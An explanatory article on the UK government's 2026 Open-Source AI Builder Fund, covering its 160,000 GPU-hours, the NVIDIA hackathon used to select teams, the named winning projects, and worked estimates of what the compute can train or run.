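# The UK's 2026 compute fund for open-source AI developers

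## What the government announced in June 2026

The Open-Source AI Builder Fund (the Builder Fund) is a British government scheme that gives teams of developers free time on the country's publicly funded AI supercomputers. Kanishka Narayan, then the junior minister for AI and online safety, announced it on 10 June 2026 in a keynote speech at the AI Summit London, a trade conference held during London Tech Week. The fund provides 160,000 GPU-hours of computer time, which the government values at over £500,000. It is open only to teams from Hack for Impact, a hackathon (a short contest in which teams build working software) that the government and the chipmaker NVIDIA had run the weekend before the speech.

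The compute hours came with smaller kinds of help: mentoring from the government's own AI specialists, a board of young developers to advise ministers, and a little cash from a charity. Most of the terms appear in the UK government's *New backing for open-source AI builders, data centre design challenge* (2026), the press release issued on the day of the speech. Alford's *Open Source AI Builder Pack* (2026), posted nine days later on the blog of the government's in-house AI team, added the rest. The size of each award, the cash, and the name Builder Pack for the whole package appear only in that post.

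### Computer time on public machines

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the chip that does most AI computing, and a GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Eight chips running for eight hours use 64 GPU-hours. The Builder Fund's 160,000 GPU-hours would keep one chip running day and night for a little over 18 years, or 100 chips for about 67 days. A fast chip does more work in an hour than a slow one, so how much computing the fund provides depends on the machine, which the government did not name in either text.

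The government named the AI Research Resource (AIRR) as the source of the hours. AIRR is a group of supercomputers for AI work that approved users can use for free. It currently offers two machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at the University of Cambridge, according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource*. The universities and the state run AIRR in partnership with five hardware companies, including NVIDIA, the co-host of the hackathon whose winners will use the computers.

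AIRR was free before the Builder Fund existed. In February 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the House of Lords, described it as free to scientists, public sector organisations, start-ups and small and medium-sized firms (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A start-up with a good project could therefore already ask for this kind of help. In June Narayan added a share of the machine time for hackathon teams alone. The £500,000 is best read as the value of that share, at a little over £3 per GPU-hour, and neither text gives any sign of new money behind it.

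The Builder Fund's share is small by AIRR's standards. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), which closed in July 2026, set an indicative budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, fifty times the Builder Fund's allocation. DSIT (2026) also described plans to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, at a cost of over £1 billion.

### Who does what

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) co-hosted the hackathon and made the offer. A team that wins a place in the Builder Fund must still pass eligibility checks by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, before it can use any hours. On the larger open access call, UKRI also sends the formal offers, and officials from UKRI and the responsible department jointly make the final decision on who gets the hours. It is unclear whether they divide the work the same way on the Builder Fund,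 because Alford mentions only the checks.

The mentors come from the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), the government's in-house AI team, which published Alford's post on its blog. The team builds software for public services. Through a fellowship programme, it had already brought in AI experts from British universities to write open-source tools for fields such as education and policing.

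Less than six weeks after the speech, Andy Burnham became prime minister and broke up the department. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, while the business department took on science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). With these changes, Narayan became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026). The UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* dates his joint post in BIST and the Cabinet Office to 20 July and lists AIRR under his BIST role.

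This means that the computer time and mentoring offered to Builder Pack teams now belong to different departments and no longer fall under the same minister. The Government Digital Service, which has included i.AI since January 2025, moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop's comment piece for the Institute for Government think tank, called the break-up a mistake and noted that neither of the AI minister's two departments houses i.AI. Nobody has reported any harm to the Builder Pack from the change.

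### What is in the Builder Pack

The package is for open-source AI, which developers release for others to use, study, change and share. Open-weight models meet a less strict standard. Anyone can download their trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, but developers may keep the training data and code private. People in the field disagree about how much a developer must release for a model to count as open source, and the government did not define the term in the press release or the blog post.

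The table lists the four parts. The last column gives their status on 2 July 2026, the date of an archived copy of Alford's post.

| Part | What it offers | Who provides it | State on 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder Fund | 160,000 GPU-hours in total, 10,000 to 20,000 per project | AIRR, after UKRI checks | Application link posted |
| Mentoring | Pairing with technical experts | i.AI | Application link posted |
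| Dev Board | Ten places for UK-based developers under 30 | The AI minister, as chair | "Coming soon" |
| Builder stipend | £10,000 in cash | Mozilla's charitable foundation | "Distributed" |

Nearly all of the Builder Fund's stated value is computer time. If the whole fund is given out in awards of the size Alford states, it will cover between eight and sixteen projects, each with processing worth roughly £31,000 to £63,000 at the government's valuation. Teams can use this time only to train or run models. The fund does not cover salaries, legal fees, or the living costs of a developer who takes time off work to turn a prototype into something a library or hospital could use.

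Alford asks for teams with "a credible route to further development after the hackathon" and gives preference to those that put social or public benefit first. The mentoring is meant to turn promising projects into "reusable public AI assets" that people outside the team can use.

The only cash is £10,000 from the charitable foundation of Mozilla, best known for the Firefox browser. This is about a fiftieth of the stated value of the computer time. The press release of 10 June does not mention this money.

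The £10,000 stipend appears to be a single pot shared by the mentored teams. Alford describes one stipend, ties it to the mentoring, and has the support "split between the teams selected for technical mentoring". If there were five teams, each would get £2,000. The heading, "£10k Builder Stipend", could still lead a team to expect £10,000 of its own. No statement from Mozilla was found to confirm either reading, and the number of mentored teams is not public, but a team would be unwise to plan on the larger figure. By 2 July it was too late for new applicants anyway, because the post already listed the money as distributed. Oddly, the post still linked to the mentoring application, although the money was meant for the mentored teams.

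A press release from the organisers of The AI Summit London, *UK Minister of AI Kanishka Narayan Outlines Bold Vision* (2026), overstates the value of the package a thousandfold. It describes the package as "worth more than £500 million and 160,000 GPU hours". The correct figure is £500,000, which appears in both the government's own release and Computer Weekly's report of the speech, *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*. At £500 million, an hour on one chip would cost more than £3,000, and the package would equal a quarter of the £2 billion that ministers plan to invest in all public computing power up to 2030.

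The organisers' sentence also wrongly lists the money and the hours as separate things, when the money is only the value of the hours. Their release dates the speech to 11 June, the second day of the conference, but the government gives the date as Wednesday 10 June. According to the release, Narayan also announced an open-source AI platform for voice technology, to be developed with ten British partners. This platform does not appear in either government text and is not part of the Builder Pack.

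### The minister's argument

Narayan presented all this as an answer to a question about power, arguing that who gets to shape AI matters as well as what it can do. He told the conference that Britain had "rejected technological determinism in favour of agency". Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and carries society along with it, and people usually hear AI described this way, as something that will inevitably arrive in a fixed form and leave the public to adapt. Alford made the same case more plainly, saying that a few companies in a few places build AI and everyone else has to accept what they are given.

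Narayan argues that outsiders can alter AI if its developers publish their work, but can only accept or reject what a handful of firms develop in private. Narayan expects the best tools to come from people who work in the open. Such people can live more or less anywhere, so a country that wants them has to give them a reason to stay. The government therefore offered them computing power and promised, "we will not leave you stuck at prototype".

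Narayan offered two precedents. Tim Berners-Lee made the World Wide Web open, which Narayan said removed barriers to building and created a platform that anyone could join. His second example was AlphaFold, the program from the London laboratory DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. Narayan claimed that Britain "has always chosen to open new technologies, not close them down".

These examples show well what openness can do, but they are rather poor examples of a British choice, because the British government took neither decision. Berners-Lee is British, but he invented the Web at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which released the software to the public in 1993. DeepMind has belonged to Google since 2014. AlphaFold does help Narayan's case in a way he did not draw out, though. DeepMind had Google's computers to train it on, while a team fresh from a hackathon lacks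 access to large machines. That is an argument for giving such teams computing power, even if 20,000 GPU-hours won't put them on a level with Google.

*Reframing Impact* (2026), from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, raises a harder objection to the step from openness to agency. It argues that talk of open-source AI borrows a precise term from software and offers "vibes-based reassurance in the face of industry domination". On this view, a developer may be free to change a model and still depend on the companies that control what it takes to build and run one. The Builder Fund partly answers this objection, because it provides hours on publicly funded machines, and a team needs no commercial supplier while they last. After that, the team has to look for computing power on the market again. The package is also weak evidence of independence from the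 industry, because NVIDIA co-hosted its founding event.

The UK government presented the package as backing for Britain to become "the world's go-to destination for open-source AI builders", an aim that goes well beyond the eight to sixteen projects. Its press release gave no target or date for this, so there is no official measure of success. As worded, the aim is about where people choose to work. A useful tool for finding a polling station would count as a success for the Builder Fund, but it would be little evidence that anyone had moved to Britain, or stayed there, because of the fund.

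ITPro's *The UK is betting big on the power of open source AI* (2026) quoted Andy Whitehurst, chief technology officer at the IT services company Sopra Steria, who thought the fund and the mentoring would help projects get from prototype to real use. He also said that economic uncertainty, constraints on the use of data and a fairly small home market still make Britain less attractive to some AI companies. Free computer time does not address these problems. The article also cites the industry body OpenUK, which counted more than 38,000 developers in Britain who contributed to open-source projects in the first quarter of 2026.

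### The Open-Source AI Dev Board

The Open-Source AI Dev Board is the part of the Builder Pack closest to what Narayan was arguing for, because it offers developers a say in policy. It is to have ten members, all based in the UK and under 30. The minister for AI chairs the board, which is to meet ministers, officials and the government's AI Strategy Team in a series of roundtables during 2026.

Descriptions of the board differ on how much influence its members will have. According to the press release, they get "a direct line into government" to influence how AI is used and developed. Narayan went further in the speech, saying the board would put developers "directly into the heart of government's open source AI strategy", as Computer Weekly reported. Alford describes a narrower role than advising on strategy, in which members are to give practical input and shape the department's "open-source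 AI ecosystem engagement", meaning its dealings with open-source developers. The board has no budget, vote or right to a published reply in any of these descriptions, so its influence would depend on the minister's willingness to listen.

It is also unclear who can join the board. The government listed it among its offers to the strongest hackathon projects, but the only conditions it gave are age and residence. A 35-year-old who led a winning team would be too old. The government did not say whether a 25-year-old who took no part in the hackathon could join, how it would choose the ten members, or whether they would be paid.

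The board was also the slowest part of the package to start. On 2 July, three weeks after the speech, it was still "coming soon", while the computer time and the mentoring had application links. Searches since then have found no list of members, meeting date or results. The board may still have met, as ministers hold plenty of roundtables without publicity, and the searches could easily have missed an answer in Parliament.

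The summer's changes still left the group's position uncertain, because Alford had defined its task as advising on the work of a department that no longer exists. However, its chair, Narayan, has gained influence. He now leads the AI Taskforce, which the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* put in charge of directing national AI strategy, with Lord Vallance, the former science minister, as the taskforce's chair. Regular access to Narayan would therefore help the ten young developers more now than in June. But the roundtables were due in 2026, and by early December there was no public sign of one.

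## Choosing the projects through a hackathon

Only people who entered Hack for Impact, NVIDIA's weekend contest in London from 5 to 7 June 2026, could later apply to the Builder Fund for public computing power. Narayan announced the fund three days after the contest ended, too late for anyone who first heard of it in the speech to enter. On the registration page, NVIDIA listed desktop computers as prizes and promised more to come, but did not mention time on national supercomputers.

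### The weekend

NVIDIA capped the event at 40 teams of three to five people, and everyone had to attend in person. The company approved each registration and gave priority to complete teams. People could apply alone, but they had to join whichever team NVIDIA found for them.

Every team could use a desktop AI computer, either NVIDIA's DGX Spark or HP's ZGX Nano. Both machines use NVIDIA's GB10 chip and have 128 GB of memory, enough to run a fairly capable language model without a data centre. Teams had to build agentic software, in which a language model plans a series of steps and calls other programs to carry them out. NVIDIA asked teams to use open models and run them on the desktop machine.

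The projects also had to start from City of London open data and fit one of three tracks. "Economic systems" covered tools that help people and organisations make better financial decisions, "public services" covered tools that make city services easier to find and use, and "urban operations" covered anything that improves how London runs. The City of London is only the capital's central financial district, which has its own local authority. The teams evidently took the rule to mean London as a whole, since one winner used data from eight authorities.

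HP and the computer retailer Scan sponsored the hardware, Nebius sponsored the cloud computing, and the synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs sponsored the models. NVIDIA, Scan and HP each promised one desktop AI computer as a prize, and each had its own judging panel.

### The four named winners

DSIT's press release *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026) names four winners: Codeborough, NeMo-Ray, WaitWise and Stella. It introduces them with the word "include", so there may be others. Two of the four have public code, so readers can compare the government's descriptions with the software.

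Codeborough helps people find libraries, toilets, polling stations and other local services in London. A user can ask by voice or text for the nearest accessible toilet to Brixton station, for example, and the program looks up the answer in council data. Ruiming Xing, Petros Andreou and Christos Peridis, three computer scientists at Loughborough University, built it. They won the prize for the best use of Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open models, and received a graphics card, according to the university's *Loughborough computer science researchers win award at National AI Awards*.

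The code is on GitHub under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it. According to its page there, pedroandreou's *Codeborough*, the project was built in under 24 hours. It uses Nemotron for reasoning and ElevenLabs for the voice. If the user switches off the voice and two other online services, the whole program runs on the desktop machine, and the user's questions and location stay there.

The team acknowledges that the prototype covers only 8 of London's 33 local authorities, because the other 25 have no open portal for location data, and that by default it gives the nearest polling station, which may not be the one where the user has to vote. DSIT presented Codeborough as an easy way to find "your nearest" polling station, with real-time information. That description is generous, because the program works mainly from stored map files and could send a voter to the wrong place. The team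 has left a place in the code for a postcode lookup that would find the correct station. More computing power won't add the missing boroughs, because their councils would first have to publish the data.

NeMo-Ray's software is further from its description. DSIT said that it "uses satellite connectivity to keep services running" when phone masts fail and 999 communications go down. The code in Harrishayy's *NeMo-Ray*, also on GitHub, simulates such a failure and plans a response, but it does not connect anyone's phone. It models the London part of EE's 4G network, which is due to carry Britain's new Emergency Services Network. The program uses mast positions and building shapes to trace how radio signals travel. An agent running on Nemotron can then switch off a mast in the model and find the area that loses coverage. It works out where to send mobile masts with Starlink satellite terminals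 and checks which satellites are overhead. The prototype does not yet protect any of the 300,000 frontline responders in DSIT's description, who will depend on the real network.

In a test on the City of London and Canary Wharf, the program found 53 outdoor gaps in coverage and proposed 49 new masts to close them all. That is almost one mast per gap, which no operator is likely to build. The coverage maps also use a register of masts from May 2012, so they show an old network. The program is still impressive for a weekend's work, and a planner with current data might find it useful.

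NeMo-Ray's builders call themselves GPU Goblins and have released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows free reuse. Their GitHub page does not mention the hackathon, so the link to the government's winner is inferred from the name, the subject and the team's use of a DGX Spark to develop the program.

Much less is known about the other two. WaitWise looks for patients on NHS waiting lists for planned treatment who have been missed because of gaps in coordination, then drafts memos to clinicians and letters to the patients. Stella finds business rates relief and grants that London's high-street shops have not claimed, and drafts the claims. It can also use transport, roadworks and weather data to warn a shop that it may have fewer customers. Several searches found only DSIT's descriptions of the two tools, and no code or team for either. WaitWise would be the hardest of the four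 to judge from a demonstration, because the contest used open data, which does not include patients' records, and the prototype presumably worked on invented ones.

Brunel University London's *Brunel Students Celebrate Success at NVIDIA Hackathon and National AI Awards* (2026) names a team from Brunel and Cardiff universities as winners of the hackathon: Aman Sah, Sahid Mujavar, Zohaib Estesham and Eshita Agarwal. It does not name their project, which could be WaitWise, Stella, NeMo-Ray or a winner that the government left out of its list.

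### From a prize to GPU-hours

None of these prizes included GPU-hours. Teams had to apply for compute separately, through a link that Alford posted on 19 June. Alford offers it to "selected hackathon teams building open-source AI tools in the UK", so under the post's wording, teams that won no prize could also apply.

Alford's two criteria are a credible route to further development and a positive social or public impact. The second is less strict, as it is described only as a "focus" in the selection, so a commercially useful tool with little public benefit would be at a disadvantage but not clearly ineligible. The post does not explain what makes a route credible, how much each criterion counts, who decides or when. It would help applicants to name an organisation that wants the tool and a person who will maintain it, since a weekend prototype does not show that either exists.

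The condition that the tool be open source matters because the hackathon did not guarantee it. NVIDIA required entrants to use open models and open data, but the event page had no rule that they publish their own code. A team could have won with private software and would then have had to make it open source to fit the fund's description.

At 10,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours per project, the four named winners would use between 40,000 and 80,000 of the fund's 160,000 hours, so at least half must go to other teams or stay unused. If DSIT allocates all the hours, it would make eight to sixteen awards, enough for between a fifth and two fifths of a full field of 40 teams. This suggests that an average entrant with a decent plan for the next six months had a reasonable chance.

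No list of recipients has turned up, so it is unclear which teams, if any, got compute. The closest evidence concerns the Codeborough team. A DSIT representative invited the team to the awards ceremony on 10 June, and Loughborough University reported that the department would support the software's commercialisation with technical help, resources and mentoring. The university did not say whether "resources" included GPU-hours.

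### Hackathon or open call

A hackathon has advantages for a government that wants to move quickly. Alford posted the application links only twelve days after the contest ended. Hackathon judges can watch a program run, while assessors of an open call rely mostly on a written plan. Outsiders can also check some of the work. For example, anyone can test Codeborough's data search with a single command on a computer without a GPU. The format may also attract people who would never write a grant application. Andreou said that managers had dominated earlier hackathons, whereas this one was full of founders, practitioners and PhD students.

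The prototype is weaker evidence on the fund's main criterion, the route to further development. Building a working tool in a day shows skill, but it doesn't show whether the team will maintain the tool afterwards. An established open-source project's record of releases, users and repairs would have been much better evidence, but its maintainers had no way to put the project forward. To take part, they would have had to join a team of at least three, come to London and build an agent on city data.

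Attending took money as well as time. Peridis said the win "would not have been possible" without Loughborough, which had encouraged the team to take part and paid for the trip. A volunteer without support from an employer or university would have had to pay the fare and find the free days, and some people could not have come even with funding because of a disability or a child at home.

Under the cap, forty teams of three to five people would have included between 120 and 200 developers. DSIT wrote of "hundreds of open-source AI developers", but the Loughborough team had only three members, so the total must have been below 200 unless NVIDIA raised the cap. Two hundred people would be about half of one per cent of the more than 38,000 open-source contributors OpenUK counted in Britain. This comparison somewhat understates the hackathon's reach, since many of those contributors do not work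 on AI and few need a supercomputer. An open call would not have funded more projects, but it would have let the other contributors apply.

The contest also favoured its sponsors' products. Both winners with public code use Nemotron and ElevenLabs, and Codeborough won its prize explicitly for using an NVIDIA model. London's scoring rules could not be found, but those for a similar contest in New York in April are public. There, NVIDIA, Acer and the venture capital firm Antler gave up to 30 points out of 100 for using NVIDIA's hardware and software, and up to 20 for value and impact.

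Judges do not have to apply such a scale mechanically. In *What I Learned Judging NVIDIA Spark Hack Toronto*, Grace describes a sister event with the same three themes, where the projects that stood out solved a specific problem for a clear user. The Builder Fund's criteria do not mention NVIDIA, so officials could correct for a tilt towards its products when they chose among the applicants. But they could choose only from teams willing to spend a weekend working on NVIDIA's machines.

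The choice of hardware also favoured small, local programs, which the government may not have intended. NVIDIA asked for software that runs on a single desktop computer, and the winners delivered it. NeMo-Ray, for example, can map radio coverage for all of Greater London in about nine minutes on one GB10 machine. Such a contest is an odd way to find projects that need 10,000 hours on a supercomputer. Training a new open model does need large machines, but a team that wanted to do so would have had little to show by Sunday evening.

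An open call that asked for working code along with a plan would have suited the Builder Fund's stated purpose better, and the hackathon could have been one way to apply. The best argument against an open call is that assessing hundreds of applications takes a lot of expert time, which £500,000 worth of computing may not justify. Developers who missed the weekend are also not badly harmed, since they can still seek time on the same supercomputers through AIRR's ordinary calls.

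## What 160,000 GPU-hours can do

Ten thousand GPU-hours, the smallest award from the Builder Fund, is plenty for adapting an existing open model but very little for building a general model from scratch. How much work a GPU-hour can do depends on the chip, and the government has not named the machine. On one of AIRR's standing routes, UKRI lets applicants choose between Isambard-AI and Zenith. The calculations here assume Isambard-AI, which uses NVIDIA's GH200, a chip that combines a CPU with an H100 GPU with 96 GB of memory.

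### How much machine a team gets

Each of the eight to sixteen projects will get between 10,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours. AIRR's existing routes for awards of those two sizes give users up to three months, according to *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which runs Isambard-AI. Three months is about 2,190 hours, so the smaller award would keep between four and five GPUs running day and night for that long, and the larger one about nine. Isambard-AI's GPUs are grouped in nodes of four, so the smaller award would cover one node with a little to spare. A team could also use the smaller award faster, for example on 64 GPUs for six and a half days.

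The Builder Fund's 160,000 GPU-hours are about a third of one per cent of what Isambard-AI can provide in a year. BriCS's *System Specifications* lists 168 GH200 chips in the machine's first phase and 5,280 in its second, 5,448 in all. Running together, they would use up the whole fund in a little over 29 hours (160,000 ÷ 5,448) and a 10,000-hour award in an hour and fifty minutes.

In the first months of 2025, almost 60 projects used around 100,000 GPU-hours in total on the first phase of Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*. That is about 1,700 hours per project, so even the smallest Builder Fund award is about six times what the average early project used.

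### What an hour is worth

DSIT valued the 160,000 GPU-hours at "over" £500,000, which is £3.13 per GPU-hour or slightly more. It did not explain how it arrived at the valuation.

No rental quote for this chip from late 2026 turned up, so the best comparison is with the rates developers have recently assumed when costing their own models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open models from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), assumed $2 per hour for an H100, or about £1.50 at $1.33 to the pound. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another open model, assumed €2 per hour, or about £1.70, for the older and slower A100. At £1.50 an hour, the Builder Fund would be worth £240,000 and a 10,000-hour award £15,000, about half the government's valuation.

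A small team might not get those rates, because a customer who wants four GPUs for three months has less bargaining power than Ai2, which trained on a cluster of 1,024. List prices can be much higher. A presentation from ExCALIBUR (2024), a British research computing programme, compared two Isambard-AI nodes with a rented Amazon machine that had eight H100s and cost approximately $100 an hour, or $12.50 per GPU. That price is now two years old, but it shows how much the value of an award depends on which provider a team would otherwise use. The government's £3.13 per GPU-hour is a reasonable middle figure, though for a team that would otherwise have looked for the lowest price, the award is worth perhaps half of that.

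Small jobs can use much cheaper GPU-hours. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a two-billion-parameter model trained on RTX 5090 gaming graphics cards on a budget of $5,090. The training took about 22,500 GPU-hours, at about 23 cents each. These cards have far less memory than a GH200 and do less work in an hour, but the budget was about an eighth of the official value of a 10,000-hour award.

### Training a model from nothing

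A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, over and over again. For each token of training text, making the prediction takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb that developers use widely:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

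The rule comes close to the published estimate for Apertus, a Swiss model. Apertus is fully open, meaning that its developers released the training data and code as well as the parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Apertus* that the 70-billion-parameter version took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, about 7% less, probably because it leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another.

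The other number a team needs is the chip's speed. The GH200 has a nominal peak of 989 trillion operations per second, but it spends much of its time moving data and waiting for other chips. Suppose it manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak. Then 10,000 hours provide

10,000 × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10²² operations

Training a model with 7 billion parameters takes 6 × 7 billion = 4.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so the award would be enough to train it on about 340 billion tokens.

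The assumed speed is somewhat optimistic for Isambard-AI. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports 270 to 300 trillion operations per second in the main training stages of an 8-billion-parameter model, measured on the same chip under the same 660-watt power limit that BriCS sets. The team used 1,024 GPUs at once, which usually slows training somewhat, but it had supercomputer engineers to tune the software, and few hackathon teams do.

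*LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, is a closer guide to what such a team could expect, because its researchers ran the default code on GH200s without special tuning. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 32 billion tokens took 233 GPU-hours or, by the rule, about 230 trillion operations per second. A four-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens took 1,700 GPU-hours, or about 310 trillion per second. A team would do well to plan on 300 trillion (3 × 10¹⁴) and not count on more.

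| Useful operations per second, per GPU | Operations in 10,000 hours | Tokens for a new 7-billion-parameter model | GPU-hours to fine-tune that model on 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10²² | 340 billion | 29 |
| 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10²² | 260 billion | 39 |
| 2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.7 × 10²² | 170 billion | 58 |

A 20,000-hour award would double the number of tokens, and a model with twice the parameters would halve it. Crashes and restarts also reduce the total. Xu and colleagues found that start-up, saving and stalls cut the effective speed of their 70-billion-parameter run by roughly 30%.

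Whether 260 or 340 billion tokens is enough depends on what the model is for. A common benchmark is about 20 tokens per parameter, which *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses as its unit for training budgets. For a 7-billion-parameter model that is 140 billion tokens, well within the award at any speed in the table. The benchmark is meant to get the best model from a fixed training budget. Developers now train far past it, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one trained briefly. Ai2 trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on nearly 6 trillion tokens. A Builder Fund team with 10,000 hours could manage about a twentieth of that, and few people would have reason to choose the resulting model over Olmo 3, which is free to download.

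### Against Apertus and Olmo

Reported GPU-hours for fully open models show that the fund provides far less compute than training a competitive one requires. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours used to train the Olmo 3 family. Its figures for the base models cover the initial training on raw text through an early round of fine-tuning.

| Model | Chip | GPU-hours | Number of 10,000-hour awards | Source |
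|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 32 billion tokens | GH200 | 233 | 0.02 | *LinMix* |
| 4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens | GH200 | 1,700 | 0.17 | *LinMix* |
| Puro-2B | RTX 5090 | 22,500 | 2.3 | *Puro-2B* |
| Olmo 3 7B base | H100 | 246,513 | 25 | Morrison and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 32B base | H100 | 1,120,912 | 112 | Morrison and colleagues |
| Apertus 70B | GH200 | about 6 million | 600 | Hernández-Cano and colleagues |

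The whole Builder Fund, given to one team, would not have been enough to train the smaller Olmo. Training Apertus 70B took more than 37 times as much compute as the fund provides. Upgrading an existing model can also take a lot of compute. For Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, Xu and colleagues continued training the existing 8-billion-parameter model to add images and sound, and the main stages alone took roughly 225,000 GPU-hours.

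These figures are also too low, because they count only the runs that worked. Morrison and colleagues found that 82% of the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3 went on development, which includes experiments, failed runs and the search for good settings. A team that copies a published recipe can skip much of this work, but not all of it. If it plans to use its whole award on one training run, it will have no hours left for the rest.

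*EngGPT2* is a more favourable comparison for the fund. Its developers put the full training cost at €500,000, slightly less than the Builder Fund's stated value. They used 250,000 hours on A100s, at only about 21% of the chips' peak speed, for a total of 5.7 × 10²² operations. At 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the same work would take about 53,000 hours on Isambard-AI, a third of the fund. So the government could have backed one modest general model with these hours, including a fair number of failed attempts. It chose to split them between eight and sixteen projects, which leaves too little for a model like this but suits application builders better.

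Small models need much less compute. One 10,000-hour award would cover about 40 runs of the one-billion-parameter model in *LinMix*, enough to compare training data or methods properly. *Search From the Start* (2026) tests a new way of training models to search. Its main experiments used about 2,240 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's newer B200 chips to train eight models with between 400 million and 3.3 billion parameters. The reported operations add up to about 6.3 × 10²¹, which would take roughly 5,800 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI at the planning speed, so a good research project of this kind would fit within the smaller award even on the older chip.

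### Adapting an existing model

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller set of examples for a particular use. By the same rule, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 29 GPU-hours at the optimistic speed and 39 at the planning speed.

A billion tokens, roughly 750 million English words, is also more than most teams will have. A team that collected 20,000 sample conversations of 500 tokens each and trained on them three times would process 30 million tokens and need little more than one GPU-hour. Memory is the tighter limit. Ordinary fine-tuning has to store the parameters, the planned corrections to them and a record of earlier corrections, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter. For 7 billion parameters this is 112 GB, more than one GH200's GPU holds, so the team would have to spread the job over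 at least two.

A popular method called LoRA avoids most of this by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of added ones. *MoE²-LoRA* (2026) used a variant of it on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. Each run took up to three hours on eight H800s, which are similar to H100s, for a total of at most 24 GPU-hours. All the experiments in the paper took about 200 GPU-hours, so a team with 10,000 could repeat the whole study about 50 times.

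The award starts to look well sized for teaching a model a new language or specialist field, which takes far more text. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists a version of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma that its developers adapted for South-East Asian languages with about 200 billion tokens. By the rule, this takes 1.08 × 10²² operations, or almost exactly 10,000 hours at the planning speed. The guide gives only 1,350 H100-hours. Doing the whole job in that time would require more than twice the chip's peak speed, so the figure probably covers only a later stage of fine-tuning. The guide's figure of about 76,000 hours for a 70-billion-parameter model with the same amount of text is more plausible, and is nearly half the Builder Fund.

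Language models that cover Welsh, Gaelic and Cornish are a British equivalent. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* lists them among Isambard-AI's current uses. These languages have far less than 200 billion tokens of text, so a team training an open model of moderate size would probably run out of good data before it ran out of GPU-hours.

Reinforcement learning is the exception, and it uses a lot of GPU time. Developers use it to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The model attempts each problem many times, and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed. The rule of thumb is little help in estimating the GPU-hours needed, because most of the time goes on writing the attempts. In Ai2's runs, the GPUs that updated the model sat idle for about 75% of the time while they waited for other GPUs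 to finish writing attempts. This idle time counts in full against an allocation.

Morrison and colleagues report 10,046 GPU-hours for the last stages of turning the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 into a reasoning model, and 4,169 for a version that answers directly. A single run for the reasoning model would use up the smaller award. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, 70% of the Builder Fund. A team that wants to try reinforcement learning should pick a model well below 7 billion parameters or a narrow task with short answers.

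### Running a model

Using a trained model to answer requests is called inference. The chip first processes all the request's tokens at once, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token it has to fetch all the parameters from memory, so memory speed limits how fast it can write. Software works around this by answering many requests together, since one fetch can serve them all.

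An open model with 32 billion parameters, the size of the larger Olmo 3, fills 64 GB at two bytes per parameter. That leaves room on one GH200 GPU for about 32 requests at a time, each with 1,500 tokens of input and 500 of output. Their working data adds about 16 GB, so each step, which produces one token per request, has to move about 80 GB. The GH200's memory delivers about 4,000 GB per second, enough for 50 steps, or 1,600 tokens, per second. Real software might reach half of that, 800 tokens per second.

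Writing 500 tokens then takes 0.63 seconds of one GPU's time. Processing the 1,500 input tokens takes 1,500 × 2 × 32 billion ≈ 10¹⁴ operations, or 0.32 seconds at the planning speed. Each request therefore takes just under a second, so one GPU could answer about 90,000 requests a day and four about 360,000. A 10,000-hour award would keep four GPUs running for 104 days.

This assumes a steady stream of requests day and night, which no public service has. If the busiest hour brings three times the average traffic, four GPUs can handle about 120,000 requests a day without queues. Each user would see about 25 tokens per second, which is faster than people read but a little slower than commercial hosting. Xu and colleagues measured 30 to 68 tokens per second when they timed the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 on six services. Longer answers, bigger models and less efficient software would lower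 the daily total, and a model that reasons at length could cut it by a factor of ten or more.

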